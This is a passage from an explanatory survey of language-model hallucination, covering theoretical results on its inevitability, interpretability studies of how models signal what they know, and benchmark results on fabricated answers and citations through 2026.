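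Another problem is that the definition counts any mismatch with the ground truth as a hallucination. If the ground truth is "56", then "fifty-six" and "I don't know" are both hallucinations. Bowen Xu (2025), who was not involved in the earlier paper, objects in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* that sentences and meanings don't match up one to one and that an admission of ignorance is not simply a wrong answer.

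Xu and colleagues address abstention, writing that a model may decline any number of questions and will never hallucinate if it never answers. But if it answers even one question from outside its training data, the diagonal construction can make that answer false in some formal world. The reply is formally correct, but it matters little in practice, as Kalai and colleagues' database and calculator show. The calculator correctly computes new sums and "hallucinates" only in worlds with different arithmetic.

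### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the negative result and strengthen it. They allow several acceptable outputs for each input, and prove that there is a single ground truth for which every program gives wrong outputs on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute this ground truth, because such a program would never be wrong. They then argue that errors should be measured by how likely a user is to meet one, not by how many inputs produce them.

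Suppose half of the questions people ask are at most 100 characters long, a quarter are 101 to 200, an eighth are 201 to 300, and so on. Suppose also that a model answers every question of up to 2,000 characters correctly and every longer one wrongly. It gets infinitely many questions wrong, because there are infinitely many longer ones, but the chance that a given question is longer than that is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the model can handle 3,000 characters, the chance falls to about one in a billion, and the number of questions it gets wrong is still infinite.

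Suzuki and colleagues describe a training method and prove that it can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero for any ground truth and any distribution of questions. They assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the ones people ask later, that every training answer is acceptable, and that there is enough data. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a limit on how common long questions are.

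The method is rote memorisation. The program stores every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. In the worst case, it must see most of the possible strings up to the length it has to handle. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters alone. Suzuki and colleagues show that the data needed grows exponentially with length in the worst case for any method, because their proof allows ground truths with no pattern to learn. They don't think real models need so much data, since real language has many patterns.

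They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is at fault, and the diagonal proof doesn't explain it. That seems right, but we may be very far from having enough data for arbitrary facts. The memorising program fails when a question is new to it, and the singleton rate estimates how often that happens. Kalai and Vempala noted that this rate often hardly falls with more data.

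### Abstention and open worlds

Imamura asked what remains of the limit if "I don't know" never counts as a hallucination. A program can then avoid hallucination by always abstaining, so the question becomes how much it can answer without hallucinating.

In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a refutation, and some have neither. A program could search for a proof and a refutation side by side and answer when it finds one. It would never be wrong and would eventually answer for every statement that has a proof or a refutation, but it would search forever on the others. Imamura's theorem implies that no program can do the same job and always stop. A program that always stops and is never wrong about the statements that have a proof or a refutation must abstain on some of them.

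A model that can abstain can therefore avoid these errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. The result also depends on the subject. For example, a procedure exists that can decide every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, although Xu and colleagues list deciding such statements as a hard task because the procedure can be extremely slow.

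Bowen Xu also argues that hallucination is inevitable, but his argument draws more on David Hume than on Turing. He separates false memorisation, where a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends past experience to a new case and gets it wrong. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, but he considers false generalisation inevitable in an "open world", where the future need not resemble the past and nobody can list all the tasks in advance. He makes the same point in reply to Suzuki and colleagues, whose theorem requires training questions to resemble later ones. He also does not want a system to abstain on everything new, since one that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2.

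This argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of the error rate, and it applies to people as well. It supports the claim that some error always remains. Bowen Xu adds that a separate program for detecting hallucinations wouldn't solve the problem because it would also have to generalise. But an imperfect detector can still catch many errors, so this is no reason to think hallucination can't be reduced.

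### Generating without errors, and what it costs

Another line of theory begins with *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). The paper describes a game in which an adversary picks a "language", here any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one at a time, and after each one the generator must produce a new string from the same language, without being told whether it was right. Mark Gold had shown in the 1960s that it is generally impossible to work out which language the adversary picked. Surprisingly, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it is still possible to generate from it. For any countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a method that makes only finitely many errors.

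For example, suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some lowest number upwards, and the examples so far range from −5 to 20. A generator that always outputs an integer higher than any example so far, such as 21, is never wrong, even though it can't determine which set is the language.

This bears on Marcus and Davis's argument, since the generator, like a model in pretraining, has no examples labelled false. The lack of such labels evidently does not rule out error-free output in principle. But the generator can check whether any string belongs to any candidate language, which language models cannot do. Even so, it cannot determine when it has made its last error.

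The generator in the example gives up breadth, since it never produces −6 even if the language includes it. To produce the whole language and nothing else, it would have to produce −6 if the numbers continue downwards and avoid it if they stop at −5, but we can't tell which is the case from any finite set of examples. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that the problem is general. For most interesting collections of languages, no generator that writes one token at a time can eventually produce everything in the language and nothing outside it. Unlike the calibration bound, this result concerns only which strings a model can produce, not how it spreads its probability.

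Kalavasis and colleagues also found that the generator can achieve both aims for any countable list if it sees examples of strings that don't belong as well as strings that do. In the example, learning that −6 is wrong would be enough. They suggest that negative feedback in post-training may serve the same purpose.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that the trade-off is also milder when full coverage is not required. In later work, Kleinberg and Wei found a method that eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the language. No method can guarantee more, because the generator may not repeat the adversary's examples, and these can make up the other half.

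Panigrahi and colleagues studied generators that go on making errors forever. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, they constructed a collection of languages on which that rate is the lowest long-run share of errors that any method can achieve. On another collection, the errors never stop but their share falls to zero. Suzuki and colleagues drew the same distinction between the number of errors and their frequency.

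This hierarchy exists only for uncountable collections, which have too many members to fit in even an infinite list. An endless supply of arbitrary facts is enough to produce one. One construction divides the strings into an infinite series of boxes. Some strings in each box are false, and the contents of the other boxes don't help identify them. A generator that isn't allowed to repeat itself has to keep opening new boxes and guessing, much as a base model guesses strangers' birthdays.

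## What models can tell about their own knowledge, and how often they make things up

These theorems don't establish what a trained model contains. A generator opening a new box has no prior information about it, but a chatbot that has just produced a birthday may have some internal sign of whether it recalled the date or guessed it. Marcus and Davis assumed there was no such sign, and researchers have since looked for one.

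### Asking the model, and asking it again

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models of up to 52 billion parameters could judge their own answers. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true, taking the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. The larger models were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and the gap widened when they were also shown several of their other attempts at the same question.

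In the second test, the researchers trained a model to estimate, from the question alone, its chance of answering correctly. A model trained on trivia still gave informative estimates on other subjects, though they were poorly calibrated. The estimates also rose, as they should, when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford instead asked a model the same question several times. Their program groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then calculates entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. Ten answers in one group give an entropy of 0, and ten answers in ten groups give ln 10, or about 2.3. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai would get the highest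 possible score for three attempts.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that abstained whenever its entropy was high would therefore make fewer errors, although it would also withhold some correct answers. This counts against the claim that nothing in the model could reduce hallucination. But the method can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time, for instance because its training text repeats a common mistake.

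### How one model declines to answer

These tests show that a signal exists, but not where it comes from. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number plays a part in many unrelated computations. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce those computations using millions of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular athlete. They could then trace which features strengthen or weaken others, and test the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

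When researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of such a person. The difference came from a group of features the researchers labelled "can't answer". These are active by default in a conversation with a user, so the model's default is to decline. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active and grow stronger.

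When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features and asked Haiku about Batkin, its answer was fairly consistently that he plays chess. This is good evidence that the features control the behaviour rather than merely accompany it.

The same mechanism can go wrong without anyone interfering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. The researchers think Karpathy's name is familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model can't recall any of his papers, so it produces a plausible title. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Haiku declined to answer.

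The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Haiku is only one model. But Javier Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in Google's open Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They identified directions in the internal state that separate known from unknown films, cities, songs and athletes. Pushing the state along these directions could make the chat model refuse questions about famous people or make up facts about invented ones.

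They had found the directions with tools trained on the base model. Training on prediction alone had therefore produced a signal of what the model knows about, and the model seems to have learned to use it during post-training. Marcus and Davis's account implies that a system that learns only how people use words would have no such signal.

### Recognising a name and knowing the answer

One objection is that these features track familiarity and have little to do with truth. The Karpathy example already shows that the two can differ, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. It used 350 short questions about artworks and research papers. Some of these works didn't exist, and others were real but obscure, such as artworks in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Within each subject, both kinds of question used the same wording. The models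 tended to decline questions about the invented works and guess about the obscure ones.

Familiarity could explain this result. An invented title does not appear in the training text, while an obscure real one may appear just often enough to look familiar. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model also guesses about obscure real titles because it has some chance of being right, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. Fan and colleagues' experiment can't separate the two explanations.

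In *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Chi Seng Cheang and colleagues looked for the same difference in models' internal states. They separated errors that draw on what the model has learned about the subject, such as naming the city where a politician made their career as their birthplace, from errors that have no connection with the subject. The unconnected errors had distinctive internal states that a detector could pick out. Errors based on learned associations involved the same recall process as correct answers, and their internal states overlapped with those of correct answers. Cheang and colleagues concluded that the states encode patterns of recall, not truthfulness.

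This conclusion is probably too broad. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 2 models as they read statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". True statements like this usually also have familiar wording, so Marks and Tegmark added negated statements, where the true ones were often less probable text than the false ones. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but "France" is a more familiar continuation of "Paris is not in". Classifiers trained on both plain and negated statements still separated true from false on other subjects.

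The two results are compatible, because Marks and Tegmark used facts that the models had learned well. A model can represent whether a statement agrees with what it has stored. When it has stored something misleading, or has only a vague association, its internal state may not show that a statement is false. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory predicts errors of this kind, in which the model cannot distinguish some falsehoods from facts.

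Models have usable signals about their own knowledge, and these are better at revealing when a model doesn't know something than when it believes something false. For arbitrary facts about strangers, the main problem is that the model doesn't know them, so post-training can make use of these signals. Whether developers have used them well can be judged by measuring how often models make things up.

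### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that records abstentions separately. The original set has 6,000 questions on business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that leading models found hard. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The models have no web search and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

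Two of the scores are easy to confuse:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so a rate of 70% doesn't mean that 70% of its answers are false. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

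At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 68% correct, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. That is about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 58% correct and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, so it answered 4 or 5% of all questions wrongly. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had 48% correct and a hallucination rate of 4%.

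| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The shares are rounded, and some are calculated from the other columns. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gives about eleven times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which may be fair for a pub quiz but is much too lenient for a question about a drug dose.

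The first two rows come from the launch in November 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero and Claude 4.1 Opus led. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, revised faulty ones and added new ones. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, so these changes don't explain the improvement since launch.

Faulty questions do limit finer comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon a hallucination rate of 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones, with almost the same accuracy. Faulty questions may account for some of the difference, since a mistake in the answer key turns a correct answer into a "hallucination", and these false errors make up a larger share of the total when a model makes few real ones.

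The rates haven't fallen steadily with each release, either. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although the newer model ranked second in accuracy. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 70% of the questions right, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 18% of all the questions incorrectly. If it got 60% right, it would have answered about 24% incorrectly.

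### Size, training and caution

A low hallucination rate on its own is easy to achieve. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the old version, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. This is a very small model, with about a billion parameters, so it can't have achieved that rate by knowing the answers. A program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have placed it fourth at launch.

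The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. It answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but now out of 30, and its rate rises to 33%. Something like this may have happened between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, as the rate rose from 48% to 69% while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 22%.

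Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate didn't consistently fall. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, the lowest at launch. GPT-5 got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. On these figures, Haiku answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Larger models know more facts, but how a model behaves when it doesn't know something seems to depend mostly on how its developers trained it.

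Argon's error rate is low largely because it abstained on, or only partly answered, half of the questions. On the old version, its accuracy was 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's, partly, perhaps, because it withheld some correct answers. Carbon then gained 10 points of accuracy over Argon while adding only 2 or 3 points of wrong answers, so a model can know more without going back to guessing. But these finished products differ in many ways, and measuring how much size, data and rewards for abstaining each contributed would require an experiment that varied them one at a time.

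Still, without looking anything up, one commercial model gives wrong answers to only about 2% of hard factual questions. That is hard to reconcile with the view that errors must stay frequent, though the tradeoff is that the model gets only half of the test right.

### Long answers with sources

Abstaining is easy when a question is short, but someone who asks for an overview of a branch of law wants several paragraphs with references, and a model can go wrong in any of them. HalluHard tests this kind of answer with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models must cite a source for each factual claim. A program then samples the claims, fetches the cited documents and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim.

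Without web search, 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's output failed the check on average, as did 54% of GPT-5.2's when it reasoned before answering. With web search, the rates fell to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38% for GPT-5.2. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The rates also include more than false claims, since a true claim with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination. In programming, one invented function makes the whole response count as a hallucination.

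Model size helped more clearly here than on AA-Omniscience. The average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, probably because the models seldom abstained in long answers, so the results depended more on their knowledge. Reasoning before answering lowered the rate for the GPT models but made no real difference for DeepSeek's.

Web search sharply reduced made-up references. On the research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims whose source was missing or wrong fell from 39% to 7%. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 84% to 30%, compared with a fall from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. One reason unsupported claims remained is that many papers are available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they could confirm that a paper existed but had to guess its contents. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 did slightly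 worse with search than without.

Errors also carry over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again in later ones, because the model's earlier text becomes part of its prompt. In programming, the rate instead fell over the conversation, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Easy questions, several times over

Accuracy on hard questions is a poor measure of everyday reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a group only if its answers are consistently correct across the variants and repeated attempts.

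The five best models answered 96 to 98% of single attempts correctly. By the strict measure, they averaged 86%, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4%. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. Much of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers all right only 89% of the time.

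The test makes models look worse than they would on easy questions chosen at random, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of several earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with inventing birthdays or court rulings. But the leading models got the answer right at least some of the time in every group, so they had the ability but didn't use it reliably, much like GPT-3 with the grape juice when the wording changed.

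### Checking from outside

A user can't rely on a model that is right 97% of the time without some way to find the other 3%. HalluHard's judging program, one attempt at this, agreed with human readers 97% of the time on whether a reference was right. On whether the source supported the claim, it agreed with them 88% of the time, while the two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. So the program would catch many errors, but it uses a language model to read the sources and also makes mistakes.

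Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The model writes its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean rejects the proof if it cites a theorem that doesn't exist or includes a step that doesn't follow. The model's reliability then hardly matters, except that a less reliable model needs more attempts. If 999 of its 1,000 attempts contain a false step, Lean rejects those 999 and accepts the one correct proof.

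Kelly and colleagues contrast models' failures on tasks like counting mugs with two examples of work that used formal checking: AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Combining a neural network with explicit rules is close to the hybrid that Marcus has asked for, although here the rules are in a separate program and the model can remain an ordinary language model. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, so a person still has to do that.
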